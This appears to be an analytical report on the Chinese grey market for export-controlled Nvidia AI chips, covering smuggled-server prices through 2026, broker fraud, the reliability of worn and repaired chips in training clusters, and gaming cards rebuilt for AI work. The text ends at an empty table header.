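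*倒卖B300* ("Reselling the B300"), an October 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, follows brokers who try to match buyers with sellers. One of them, Zhou Zijie, had made money in 2020 by reselling the raw material for face masks. He flew to Shenzhen in August 2026 after hearing that the city had 1,000 B300 servers in stock. Told that an owner was staying at a hotel, he went there and found 40 or 50 other brokers waiting in the lobby and the street outside. Other newcomers to the trade had run restaurants or beauty salons. After nearly two months, Zhou had not closed a deal.

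Another broker, Zhang Yilin, did see the goods when he visited three warehouses in Hong Kong in September. He counted at least four B300 servers, eight with H100s and more than ten with H200s. His customer, a Shenzhen company, had come for four servers with AMD's MI350X, which American rules also restrict, and took two away that day. The parties haggled over who should pay China's 13% value-added tax, and then a bank transfer failed. A trading company took over the transaction and took the profit.

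Reselling a controlled chip inside China is legal, but bringing it into the country may not be. Caijing warns that brokers, financiers and shippers who help bring in smuggled servers can be treated as accomplices under Chinese law too, and that a court may not protect a contract for goods of unlawful origin. A buyer who is cheated therefore has little prospect of recovering the money.

### Prices from 2024 to 2026

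Controlled chips have sometimes been cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. In September 2024 the Financial Times found four small Chinese cloud companies renting out servers with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, according to TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024). Similar servers cost about $10 an hour in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. The A100 was already four years old. The companies had also obtained some H100s, and people sometimes repeat the A100 prices as if they were for H100s.

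Rents don't always follow purchase prices, since they also depend on how many customers want capacity that month. Still, after two years of American controls, Chinese customers could rent A100s at a 40% discount, so this kind of computing power had not become expensive and the chips could hardly have been very scarce.

In mid-2025, B200 racks cost $489,000, or roughly 3.5 million yuan. According to Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China*, this was about 50% above the American price, which would therefore be about $326,000.

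By the end of 2025, the premium on the newest hardware had almost disappeared. According to Reuters figures in Benzinga's *Nvidia's Forbidden Fruit*, a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan (about $565,000) in China and about $500,000 in the United States, a ratio of 1.1. If the Chinese price included the 13% tax, smuggling added almost nothing to it.

Prices rose early in 2026 and then jumped. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026) cites four industry sources who said in April that a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million). They attributed the price to a smuggling crackdown that was drying up supply and to Chinese technology companies' demand for more computing power. The timing fits the March charges against the three Supermicro associates. American prices had risen too, but only to about $550,000.

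In June, several Chinese chip traders told the Financial Times that a DGX B300, Nvidia's own version of the server, sold for more than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), double the price six months earlier, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*. The newspaper used an American price of $400,000, well below the other estimates. The $1.1 million price is 2.75 times that figure but twice $550,000, so the reported premium depends considerably on which American price the writer uses.

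Prices for older chips rose even faster. A server with eight A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, cost up to 600,000 yuan ($82,000) in June 2026, about three times its price in late 2025, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). Eight A100s have the peak speed of about 2.5 H100s, so the server cost $32,000 per H100e, compared with around $57,000 for a B300 server at $1.1 million. Even at the tripled price, buyers with enough electricity and floor space, and with work that suits small machines, could get more computing power for their money from A100s.

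Prices rose most steeply in the autumn. Caijing reports that sellers in Shenzhen asked more than 15 million yuan for a B300 server in September and more than 17 million (about $2.5 million) on 10 October. The Washington Post found asking prices of $3 million to $3.4 million in late November, up from $2 million two months earlier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that the same server sells for $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the markup at five to six times.

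The table lists the prices for complete eight-chip servers. It uses a US price of $550,000 for the B300 from April 2026 and converts the autumn's yuan prices at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Date | Server | Price in China | Ratio to US price | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | A100 (rent) | $6 an hour | 0.6 | Cloud companies' charges |
| May–July 2025 | B200 | $489,000 | 1.5 | Sales contracts and interviews |
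| Late 2025 | B300 | $565,000 | 1.1 | Industry sources |
| April 2026 | B300 | $1.0 million | 1.8 | Industry sources |
| June 2026 | B300 | $1.1 million | 2.0 | Traders' interviews |
| 8 Sept 2026 | B300, delivery in 4–8 weeks | $1.5 million | 2.8 | A purchase contract |
| Sept 2026 | B300, in stock | $2.2 million | 4.1 | Asking prices |
| 10 Oct 2026 | B300, in stock | $2.5 million | 4.6 | Asking prices |
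| Late Nov 2026 | B300 | $3.0–3.4 million | 5.5–6.2 | Asking prices |

Epoch AI assumes that smuggled chips cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. That range is reasonable for 2025, though perhaps a little high for the end of that year, but it is much too low for the second half of 2026.

### Asking prices and real sales

A Shenzhen server contract dated 8 September 2026, which a salesman showed to Caijing, set the price at 10.3 million yuan including tax, with delivery in four to eight weeks. That month, sellers in the city were asking nearly 50% more for the same kind of server in stock.

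Part of the difference pays for speed, but much of it reflects the risk that a server bought in advance will never come. The contract fined the seller 5% of the price for late delivery. If the seller sold the buyer's server to somebody else, the fine was 30%, plus a refund with interest. That sounds strict until one compares it with the price of a server in stock. Ignoring the interest, a seller who broke the contract would gain

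15.0 − 10.3 − (0.3 × 10.3) = 1.6 million yuan

per server, or about $240,000. The contract therefore gave the seller a reason to cheat on the day it was written, and every further rise in price made the reason stronger. In general, a 30% fine stops working once the price for immediate delivery is more than 1.3 times the contract price.

Zhou told Caijing that the B300s for immediate sale had all come from broken contracts of this kind. He can't have known about every server in the city, but suppliers do have an incentive to break contracts. If he is mostly right, the $3 million prices apply only to a small part of the market. Better-connected customers order ahead and pay less, as long as their supplier values their future business more than a quick profit.

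It is not certain that anyone paid $3 million for a server. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (Fang, 2026) summarises an early December South China Morning Post report that gave the same price. Resellers in Shenzhen said the B300 was out of stock and that customers who wanted something immediately would have to take H200s, H100s or A100s. A stallholder can name a price for a server he does not have and look for one after a customer agrees. Dozens of brokers may also be advertising the same machine, which would make the stock look larger than it is.

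Some hardware does end up in use. Lin Qian, a former partner in an overseas investment bank, told Caijing that she and her friends had built a data centre in Guizhou province in 2025, when prices were lower. She said it has about 512 servers with H200s, 128 with H100s and 64 with B300s. A large internet company rents all of it, and it runs at full load. With eight chips in each server, this is about 5,600 chips, or 6,300 H100e, more than a third of the number of H100s that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. Caijing does not say how she got the machines, and the count relies on her account. If it is right, this one private data centre holds far more chips than reporters have seen in warehouses and market stalls.

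Like her customer, many Chinese technology companies avoid having Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of American sanctions, Pan and colleagues report. They rent from someone like Lin instead. In April 2026 a B300 server in China rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month (about $27,000, or $4.70 per chip per hour) on a one-year contract, according to Benzinga. At that rate, an owner who had paid $1 million would recover the price in about three years, before electricity and staff costs.

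### What the premium does to a budget

The cost of a server per hour of useful work is its price divided by the hours its chips spend working. Eight chips that run for four years and are busy 80% of the time provide about 224,000 chip-hours:

8 chips × 35,040 hours × 0.8 = 224,256 chip-hours

Each of these hours costs about $13.40 if the server is bought for $3 million, and about $2.45 if it is bought for $550,000. Electricity adds perhaps 20 or 30 cents an hour in either country. The A100's history shows that old chips can resell for a surprising amount, but even if the buyer recovered a third of the $3 million after four years, each hour would still cost about $8.90. Fang reports that at the end of November anyone could rent a B300 in the United States for $7.19 an hour.

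A Chinese buyer paying $3 million for a server that costs an American company $550,000 gets 18% as much hardware for the same money. With $100 million, an American company can buy about 180 B300 servers and a Chinese one 33. Assuming the same utilisation and uptime that Meta achieved, the American company's servers could repeat the training of Llama 3's largest model in about a year. The Chinese company's would need more than five years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

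This changes the conclusion for smuggled servers. The buyer's cost per unit of delivered compute was 1.6 to 2.1 times the normal amount, but at $3 million, with the same 95% running time, it is 5.7 times, which is higher than the fivefold cost for the inferior chip in the earlier example. A Chinese company that can get Huawei processors at a sensible price then has good reason to consider them, even if they are slow and awkward to program. Fang notes a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips.

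However, few companies will have paid the full premium on all their hardware. Lin's data centre dates from when the premium was small, and a buyer who signed a contract in early August 2026 could get a B300 server for $1.35 million if the seller honoured it. Most large buyers probably did most of their buying before the autumn of 2026, so the premium affects the cost of expansion more than the cost of the hardware they already own.

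Everyone in the smuggling chain is paid out of the gap between the American and Chinese prices of a server. That gap grew from about $160,000 in mid-2025 to almost $2.5 million in November 2026, about fifteen times as much. The brokers in the hotel lobby get very little of this. Zhou hoped for a commission of about $5,000 per server, and Caijing concludes that the large profits go to trading companies outside China. Tighter enforcement makes each shipment riskier for those companies but also much more profitable, so some of the supply it removes will tend to come back by another route.

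### Why the price does not show how many chips arrive

A high premium means that buyers want more chips than they can get at the normal price. The number of chips arriving could still be rising or falling, so the premium is not a reliable measure of how well the export controls work.

Price alone doesn't show whether Chinese buyers are getting fewer smuggled servers. If the price triples and their total spending stays fixed, they get a third as many servers, but if their spending also triples because their AI products have gained users, they get as many as before. Reuters' sources in April 2026 attributed the price increase to both the crackdown and rising demand.

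The A100 shows, without any assumptions about budgets, that a chip's price can rise sharply while its supply barely changes. Nvidia stopped making it some time ago, so the number of A100s in China can hardly have changed much in the six months to June 2026, yet the price tripled. Buyers who could not get or afford newer chips bid against each other for the old ones. A similar rise in B300 prices therefore does not prove that B300 deliveries collapsed.

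A low premium is just as ambiguous. A100s may have been cheap to rent in 2024 because smugglers had brought in plenty, because Chinese firms had stocked up before the ban, or because few customers had a use for them yet. All three probably contributed. The B300's ratio of 1.1 in late 2025 is easier to interpret, because demand for the newest chip was strong by then. It suggests that smugglers were meeting most of that demand, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that B200s and B300s made up about half of the chips smuggled that year.

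Comparing rents across countries helps somewhat. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American rule of November 2026 on remote access led owners elsewhere in Asia to offer thousands of B300s for sale. After the rule, the rent for a B300 in China rose by almost 10% in about two weeks, according to Fang, while in the United States it had fallen by 7% since October. A worldwide surge in demand would have raised rents in both countries, so something was keeping Chinese customers from the cheaper supply. The comparison shows that this barrier is real, but not how many servers cross it.

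Totals in dollars have a similar weakness, because prices change. The $1 billion of sales in mid-2025 represented about 16,000 chips. At $3 million a server, the same amount would buy fewer than 2,700 chips. A $1 billion total reported in 2027 might therefore represent a sixth as much hardware as the same total in 2025.

### Fakes, frauds and the market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the American economist George Akerlof, explains how bad goods can drive out good ones, using the example of used cars. The seller knows whether a car is sound but the buyer does not, so the buyer offers less in case it is a bad one, a "lemon". Owners of sound cars find the offer too low and keep them. Lemons then make up a larger share of the cars for sale, buyers lower their offers again, and trade in good cars may stop altogether even though many people would pay what they are worth.

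The same reasoning applies to a server in Shenzhen. If a real B300 server is worth $3.4 million to a buyer who is a stranger to the seller, a fraudulent offer is worth nothing, and 80% of offers are honest, the buyer should pay no more than 0.8 × $3.4 million, or $2.72 million. An honest owner who could sell to a regular customer for $3 million would refuse. The two can trade only if at least 88% of offers are honest, so one fraud in eight offers is enough to stop trade between strangers, even when both sides would profit from it.

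If buyers can inspect the servers, sales can go ahead even when most offers are fraudulent. If sending an engineer to a warehouse for a day costs $20,000 and only one offer in five is genuine, the buyer will need about five trips to find a real server. Those trips would cost $100,000, or 3% of the server's price, which is too little to stop the sale. The inspection is not difficult. A B300 has about twice the memory of an H200, so filling the memory with data and reading it back would expose the older chip. Running calculations at full speed for a few hours would expose most worn chips.

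Nobody will spend $20,000 to check a card worth $2,000 or $3,000. I suspect this is the main reason the documented fakes are mostly gaming cards.

 
Well-documented cases of counterfeit H100s, H200s or B300s are hard to find.

Counterfeiters usually target the RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022, which the United States has restricted for China since 2023. Repair technicians have opened cards sold as 4090s and found chips from the previous generation with altered markings. Some of these cards do not start. A working RTX 3090 with a false label would be harder to detect. By Nvidia's published figures, it has about 43% of the RTX 4090's arithmetic speed but 93% of its memory bandwidth. A buyer who tested it by generating text for a single user might notice little difference, and would discover the problem only under heavier work.

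Professional buyers have made testing cards quick and easy. Gamers Nexus describes a smuggler in the western United States who drives between states with a test rig in his car. Testing a card this way takes a few minutes, so it is worth doing even for a single card.

The frauds that Caijing describes in the server trade mostly concern money and delivery. One would-be customer sent Zhou a fake picture of a large bank balance. Another claimed to represent a local fire-safety association and vanished when asked for proof of funds. Zhang once helped a company buy memory chips for more than 8 million yuan. The middleman emptied the Hong Kong account that had received the payment and left for another country, and the company bore the loss. Hardware testing could not have prevented this, because the company had no chips to test, and it can't protect a customer who pays for a server eight weeks before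 delivery.

In Shenzhen, buyers and sellers distrust each other, whereas Akerlof's sellers had no reason to doubt their buyers. Zhou's backer would not discuss a server until the customer proved it had the money. Large companies refused to provide proof because too many brokers had already wasted their time. The one time Zhou came near a real B300, its owner would sell it only to someone who also ordered eight more for later delivery. Zhou declined, and the server stayed in its warehouse even though many companies wanted it.

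In ordinary markets, a warranty or a well-known brand gives the buyer some assurance. Nvidia offers no service or support for smuggled products, and it told Reuters in 2025 that building data centres with them was inefficient technically and financially. A trusted broker can partly replace the manufacturer, because he knows which owners have delivered before, inspects the goods abroad, and arranges for the payment and the server to be exchanged at the same time. He can do this only if he expects to stay in the business, and most people in that hotel lobby did not.

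The uncertainty therefore affects mainly small and new customers. The salesman who showed Caijing the contract said that B300s from the better channels come in lots of at least 128 servers. At his September price, the smallest lot costs about $200 million. A customer of that size can send its own engineers to inspect the servers, and the supplier will want its next order. A university group looking for two servers has to deal with strangers, and may well give up or settle for something worse.

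The quality of grey-market chips can fall sharply when buyers have little choice, as it did in Russia. In October 2022 the newspaper Kommersant reported that the defect rate among chips bought from China had risen from 2% before the invasion of Ukraine to 40%. These were mostly ordinary electronic components, many of which go into a single circuit board. If a board needs ten chips and nobody tests them first, 82% of boards will work at a 2% defect rate, but fewer than 1% will work at a 40% rate.

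Nobody has published a comparable figure for AI servers in China, and the Russian figure is a poor substitute. Testing a component that costs a few dollars can cost more than the component itself, while testing a $3 million server costs very little relative to its price. Chinese buyers are also close to the warehouses and have many more sellers to choose from than Russian buyers do. They are more likely to lose money because an order never arrives than because a chip is mislabeled.

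## Worn and repaired A100 and H100 chips

Some of the A100s and H100s in China have run day and night for years. Nvidia is not allowed to repair them there, so independent workshops do. Worn chips break down more often, which hardly matters in a single server but can waste a large part of a training run on thousands of chips.

### The repair shops

*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a Reuters article published by BNN Bloomberg in July 2025, reported that about a dozen small firms were repairing Nvidia's AI chips, according to two of them in Shenzhen. One had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before adding AI chips in late 2024. It repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room for 256 servers, where it could simulate a customer's data centre. The other had switched from renting out chips to repairing them, and could handle up to 200 a month.

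The first firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, and the second charged about 10% of the chip's original price. The firms replaced fans and broken parts and traced faults in circuit boards and memory. Spare parts are hard to get without Nvidia, but Gamers Nexus found repair shops salvaging components from the dead boards of banned chips.

Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia chip generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. At full capacity, the two firms could repair 8,400 chips a year, enough to maintain roughly 17,000 to 42,000 chips. If the other ten shops averaged 100 repairs a month each, the whole trade could maintain 40,000 to 100,000. These estimates are rough because the shops reported their maximum output and had an incentive to overstate their business.

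The repairs are also evidence of smuggling, at least for the H100. The United States banned exports of the H100 to China before the chip launched, and both shops said they mostly repaired H100s. A broken A100 in Shenzhen may have been imported legally, because Nvidia sold A100s to China lawfully for about two years.

### Second-hand chips since 2025

Demand for used chips rose after Chinese regulators turned against the H20 in the summer of 2025. Digitimes' *China reportedly turning to second-hand Nvidia A100, H100 GPUs after H20 ban* described large volumes of retired equipment arriving from overseas. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*, firms were taking the old systems apart and rebuilding them for inference. Neither article gives the number of chips involved.

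Tom's Hardware argues that even a used A100 was more attractive than a new H20. That depends on the workload, since the A100 has about twice the H20's peak computing speed but half its memory bandwidth. But an H20 server cost more than 1 million yuan in mid-2025, about five times as much as an A100 server did late that year.

Used chips have since become scarcer. In June 2026, James reported a Financial Times survey which found that renting chips cost as much or more in China as in America, whereas in 2024 it had cost less. A100 prices had also tripled by then, which made repairs more worthwhile. A 20,000-yuan repair would have cost 80% of an A100's share of the server price in late 2025, but 27% in June 2026.

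The trade in used A100s and H100s remains open. A Beijing dealer offers to buy clusters of both chips, and to pay more for scarce models, in an advertisement of 2 December 2026, 林's *高价IDC服务器回收 专业上门全国当日结款* ("High prices for data-centre servers"). The dealer promises to inspect the machines, erase their data and take them away within 24 hours of signing a contract, and to pay the same day. The advertisement gives no prices or volumes.

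The future supply of used chips from abroad is less clear. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that each new generation lowers the price of old chips, which should encourage owners to sell. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. American owners who can rent out an H100 at that price have little reason to sell it to a Chinese buyer.

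### How long the chips last

In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that the company had never retired an A100 server. Goedecke cites this in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* to challenge the common claim that AI chips last three years at most, which he traces to a social media post quoting an anonymous Google engineer.

He also looks at Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. More than 95% of the GPUs in its best-cooled section survived for three years. Over 90% of those in the coolest positions of that section survived for six years, compared with just over 60% in the warmest. Titan's chips were older and used less power than an H100, so H100s may survive at different rates, but the figures suggest that cooling matters a lot. A buyer of a used server seldom knows how well its previous owner cooled it.

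The shops' figure of two to five years is consistent with this evidence. It refers to the time before a repair, after which a chip can be used again, and the shops see only the chips that break.

### Why one failure stops thousands of chips

The chips in a training run exchange results at every step, so one failure normally stops them all. The operator replaces the faulty server and restarts the job from the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, losing any work done since then.

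*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The individual chips were still fairly reliable. Because 16,384 chips were running at once, one unexpected interruption every three hours amounts to one for every 5.8 years of work by a single chip.

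A simple approximation gives the share of time that a job loses:

lost share ≈ √(2δ/M) + R/M

Here δ is the time to save a checkpoint, M is the average time between failures and R is the time to restart. The square root comes from a trade-off over how often to save. Saving every T minutes takes up a fraction δ/T of the time, and each failure destroys half an interval's work on average, which wastes a further fraction T/(2M). The total is smallest when T = √(2δM), where it equals √(2δ/M). *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on faster checkpoints, derives the same result.

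Suppose that saving takes one minute and restarting takes five. At Llama 3's failure rate, M is 186 minutes, so the job should save every 19 minutes and will lose about 13% of its time:

√(2/186) + 5/186 = 0.104 + 0.027 = 0.13

Meta lost less than 10%, partly because it had worked to shorten both saving and restarting.

No one has published a failure rate for a large cluster of worn chips. The table assumes that worn chips fail four times as often as Meta's new ones. The last column compares the compute that worn and new chips deliver, assuming both run equally fast between failures.

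| Chips in one job | Time between failures, new | Time lost, new | Time between failures, worn | Time lost, worn | Worn compared with new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 264 days | 0.2% | 66 days | 0.5% | over 99% |
| 2,000 | 25 hours | 4% | 6.3 hours | 9% | 95% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 13% | 46 minutes | 32% | 79% |

The approximation becomes less accurate as failures become more frequent, and the 32% is probably a few points too high. The worn chips would still lose about a fifth of their value in a cluster the size of Meta's, compared with almost nothing in single servers.

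### Whether a fourfold failure rate is realistic

Failure rates vary widely even among companies with new chips and Nvidia's full support. According to *TrainMover* (2024), jobs on 1,024 chips at Meta failed every 7.9 hours on average. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's training run for OPT-175B, an earlier language model, on 992 A100s needed more than 105 restarts, or one every 14 hours.

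Newer clusters have been more reliable. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a South Korean cluster of 504 B200s. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers during a Meta training run on about 32,000 chips. That is about 40% below the Llama 3 rate, assuming eight chips per server.

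| Job or cluster | Chips | Average time between stops | Years of chip work per stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta research jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 0.9 |
| OPT-175B (A100) | 992 | 14 hours | 1.6 |
| South Korean cluster (B200) | 504 | 78 hours | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 (H100) | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 |
| Later Meta run | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 |

The sources count stops in different ways, so small differences mean little. But OPT-175B's training run stopped almost four times as often per chip as Llama 3's, so Meta has already completed a training run at the rate assumed for worn chips.

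But Meta spent 56% of the training time dealing with failures, according to a survey that *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites. With one-minute saves and five-minute restarts, the formula gives a loss of less than 6% at the same failure rate. Slow recovery must therefore account for most of the lost time.

Slow storage can waste as much time as worn chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* mentions checkpoints that take 30 to 40 minutes to save to remote storage. With 30-minute saves, 2,000 new chips would lose about 20% of their time, more than twice as much as 2,000 worn chips with one-minute saves. A buyer of used chips could therefore recover much of the lost time by spending on faster storage and on software that restarts jobs automatically.

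### Finding the bad chips

Failures tend to come from a small number of machines. In the South Korean cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. In *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026) could not predict when a GPU would fail in a cluster of thousands, but they could rank the servers by risk from their past failures. The riskiest 5% went on to produce 64% of the failures.

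If a worn cluster followed the same pattern, removing that 5% would leave 95% of the chips with 36% of the failures. A failure rate four times the normal one would fall to about 1.5 times:

4 × 0.36 / 0.95 = 1.5

This is optimistic for used hardware, because age may have weakened all the chips rather than a few. The ranking also depends on a record of earlier failures, which rarely comes with a second-hand server. The new owner has to build that record by running the servers and logging their failures. Without it, an operator may repeatedly restart a job on the same defective server. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, say that such servers can make large jobs impossible to run effectively, and Meta checks its own servers every five minutes.

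Testing before purchase helps, but it misses some faults. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that the heavy load of training can expose defects that a factory stress test would miss. Some faulty chips return wrong numbers without crashing. In the run that Salpekar and colleagues describe, numerical errors on seven servers caused 37 interruptions, and finding the cause took several hours to several days each time. A small company with no specialists might not notice such errors until the model's results got worse.

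A chip can also slow down without failing, for example by lowering its speed when a worn fan lets it overheat. The other chips then wait for it at every step. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of large training jobs had slow components and took about 35% longer on average. The formula for lost time omits these slowdowns, so the table's 95% for 2,000 worn chips is closer to a best case than an average.

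Chips under repair add to the loss. GPU faults caused 59% of the unexpected interruptions in Llama 3's training, and the number of these faults was equivalent to about 10% of the chips per year. If faults occurred at four times that rate and each meant a month in a workshop, about 3% of the chips would be away at any time. At the top price of 20,000 yuan per repair, the average cost would be 8,000 yuan per chip a year. Both figures are probably too high, since a reset clears many GPU errors.

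Owners of new chips need spares too. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a language model trained on 480 GPUs in 60 servers. Its developers kept four more servers in reserve and had hardware trouble almost every week. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke et al., 2025) estimates that large systems need 5% to 20% more capacity to cover failures, even though the servers in the study were available 99.5% of the time.

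### Nvidia's case against unsupported chips

Nvidia told Reuters in 2025 that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and technical support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". In June 2026, according to James, it called data centres built from smuggled chips a "dead-end". Nvidia has good reason to say this whether or not it is true, because it wants to discourage smuggling and assure American officials that smuggled chips are of little use.

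Taken literally, the statement is wrong. If the chips were useless without Nvidia, customers would not have paid for hundreds of repairs a month, and A100 prices would not have tripled. Software advances made for newer chips can also speed up the A100, according to Alpine Macro analysts cited by Fortune (2025). Much of that software is free to download, so owners can install it without a support contract.

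Nvidia's support is still valuable. Outside China, the company usually replaces a defective chip under a warranty that normally lasts three years, whereas an owner in China has to pay for a repair and wait. *ReviveMoE* also notes that hardware in IBM's AI clusters failed at a rate of 2% to 5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. A Shenzhen workshop can replace a fan, but it may not be able to fix a failed stack of high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. High-bandwidth memory caused 23% of the interruptions in Meta's later run, more than any other component.

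The South Korean cluster shows how much expert help can matter. Nvidia's local office was one of five organisations that monitored it together. They found a storage bottleneck that appeared only when about 60 servers ran at once, and Lablup says no single team could have found it. Important software did not work properly with the B200 at first. Training speed fell by 22% as the job grew from 16 servers to 60, and the engineers had to adjust how the work was divided to recover the lost speed.

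Most of those problems came from new hardware and large scale. Engineers have had years to solve them for the A100 and H100, and Chinese companies have plenty of experience with both. The lack of support is therefore a bigger handicap for someone with a smuggled B300 cluster than for someone with a few dozen old A100 servers, even though the A100s break down more often.

### Where worn chips are nearly as good as new

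Worn chips lose very little in inference when each server holds a complete model. If one server fails, the operator can send its users to another, and the rest keep running. At four times Meta's failure rate, an eight-chip server would stop about once every 66 days. If it had to be sent away for two weeks after a quarter of those stops, it would still be available 95% of the time. Worn chips also lose very little when used to adapt an existing model on one or a few servers, the kind of work a university group can afford.

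Chip failures disrupt inference more when the model is too large for one server. Operators spread some of the largest models over many chips, and a single failure can interrupt the whole group. *ReviveMoE* presents a way to recover quickly from such failures. Without a method like this, an operator with worn chips would do better to run smaller models that each fit on one server.

Training on up to about 2,000 worn chips is practical for a competent team with fast storage, and the loss compared with new chips may be only 5% to 10%. Training on more than 10,000 worn chips becomes hard to justify. Even for 100,000 new chips, Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of ten minutes, which leaves only 44% of the time for training. They raised this to 80% by dividing the chips into groups that can fail and recover separately. Meta has published the method,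 which should also help owners of worn chips at smaller scales.

For most buyers, the chip's generation matters more than its condition. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 new H100s would take about 19 months to retrain Llama 3's largest model from scratch, and 2,000 worn ones would take about 20. The same number of worn A100s would take more than five years.

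## Gaming cards rebuilt for AI servers

Nvidia's best gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, are newer than the A100 and do the same kind of arithmetic. They don't fit well in a server, so Chinese workshops rebuild them. The rebuilt cards are useful for running AI models and for adapting or training small ones, but they are poorly suited to training the largest models because they have little memory and exchange data with each other slowly.

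### How workshops rebuild the cards

A gaming card is a circuit board with a processor, memory chips and a large cooler. Its fans blow hot air into the computer's case, which is fine for a single card. Eight of them would not fit in an ordinary server, and they would heat each other.

Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes a video of cards being rebuilt at CT, a Shenzhen company. Workers test each RTX 5090 and discard the faulty ones. Machines then lift the processor and memory off the original board and solder them onto a new one that is only two slots thick. A blower pushes the heat out of the back, so up to eight cards can share a server. CT tests each finished card for 24 hours. The video shows stacks of boxed cards from several well-known brands, so this is factory production. The article gives no failure rate for the rebuilt cards.

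The rebuilt card is no faster than the original, but it can have more memory. Some workshops have doubled the RTX 4090's memory from 24 to 48 gigabytes. That is enough to hold a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 35 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in four bits. The model does not fit on an ordinary RTX 4090 or on an RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes. According to a reader's comment under the article, the video channel Linus Tech Tips obtained one of the 48-gigabyte cards for testing.

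### Which cards Nvidia could sell to China

Gaming cards with a processing score below 4,800 need no American licence. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 score higher, so Nvidia made slower "D" versions for the Chinese market. When American limits also came to cover the RTX 5090 D, Nvidia replaced it with the weaker D v2, according to Digital Citizen's *China reportedly blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090 D v2*. The scores in the table are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds.

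| Card | Processing score | Memory (GB) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | about 5,300 | 24 | Controlled since 2023 |
| RTX 4090 D | about 4,700 | 24 | Lawful |
| RTX 5090 | about 6,700 | 32 | Controlled |
| RTX 5090 D | about 4,750 | 32 | Lawful until the American limits of 2025 |
| RTX 5090 D v2 | about 4,750 | 24 | Lawful under American rules; China reportedly blocked imports in May 2026 |

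On 15 May 2026, while Nvidia's chief executive was visiting Beijing, China added the D v2 to a list of goods banned at customs, according to a document seen by the Financial Times and cited in Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. Three weeks later, the Chinese card maker Colorful denied that any such decision existed and said it was still making and selling the card (Mujtaba, 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*). Colorful could have kept making the card under a ban if it was using processors that had already entered the country.

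People also disagree about whether the RTX 5090D V2 mattered for AI. Peddie argues in *Second best not good enough, says China* that its smaller memory and locked computing speed made it unsuitable for serious AI work. But The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports* reports that Chinese AI buyers had been using it because they could not get H200s. Peddie probably goes too far, since the card has as much memory as the RTX 4090, which handles a good deal of AI work.

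The ban made it harder to buy the strongest gaming card that Nvidia could lawfully export to China, but it can't have changed much for workshops like CT. The boxes in the video held full RTX 5090s, which were already illegal to export there.

### Training a small model on RTX 5090s

Luo, Cui and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing ran the most detailed test of these cards (*Puro-2B*, 2026). They trained a language model with 2 billion parameters from scratch on RTX 5090s, starting with 24 cards and later using 96. Training took 17.6 days and 22,514 card-hours, which they valued at about $6,900. The model scored close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on 15 tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge.

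The $6,900 covers only the chips' time in the final run. It leaves out preparing the data, earlier experiments, failed runs, networking and salaries, so a laboratory starting from nothing would spend much more.

The table shows the figures the team used to choose its hardware. Link bandwidth is the total for both directions, and the last column gives peak 16-bit operations per dollar, in billions of billions.

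| Chip | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) | Cost per hour | Operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
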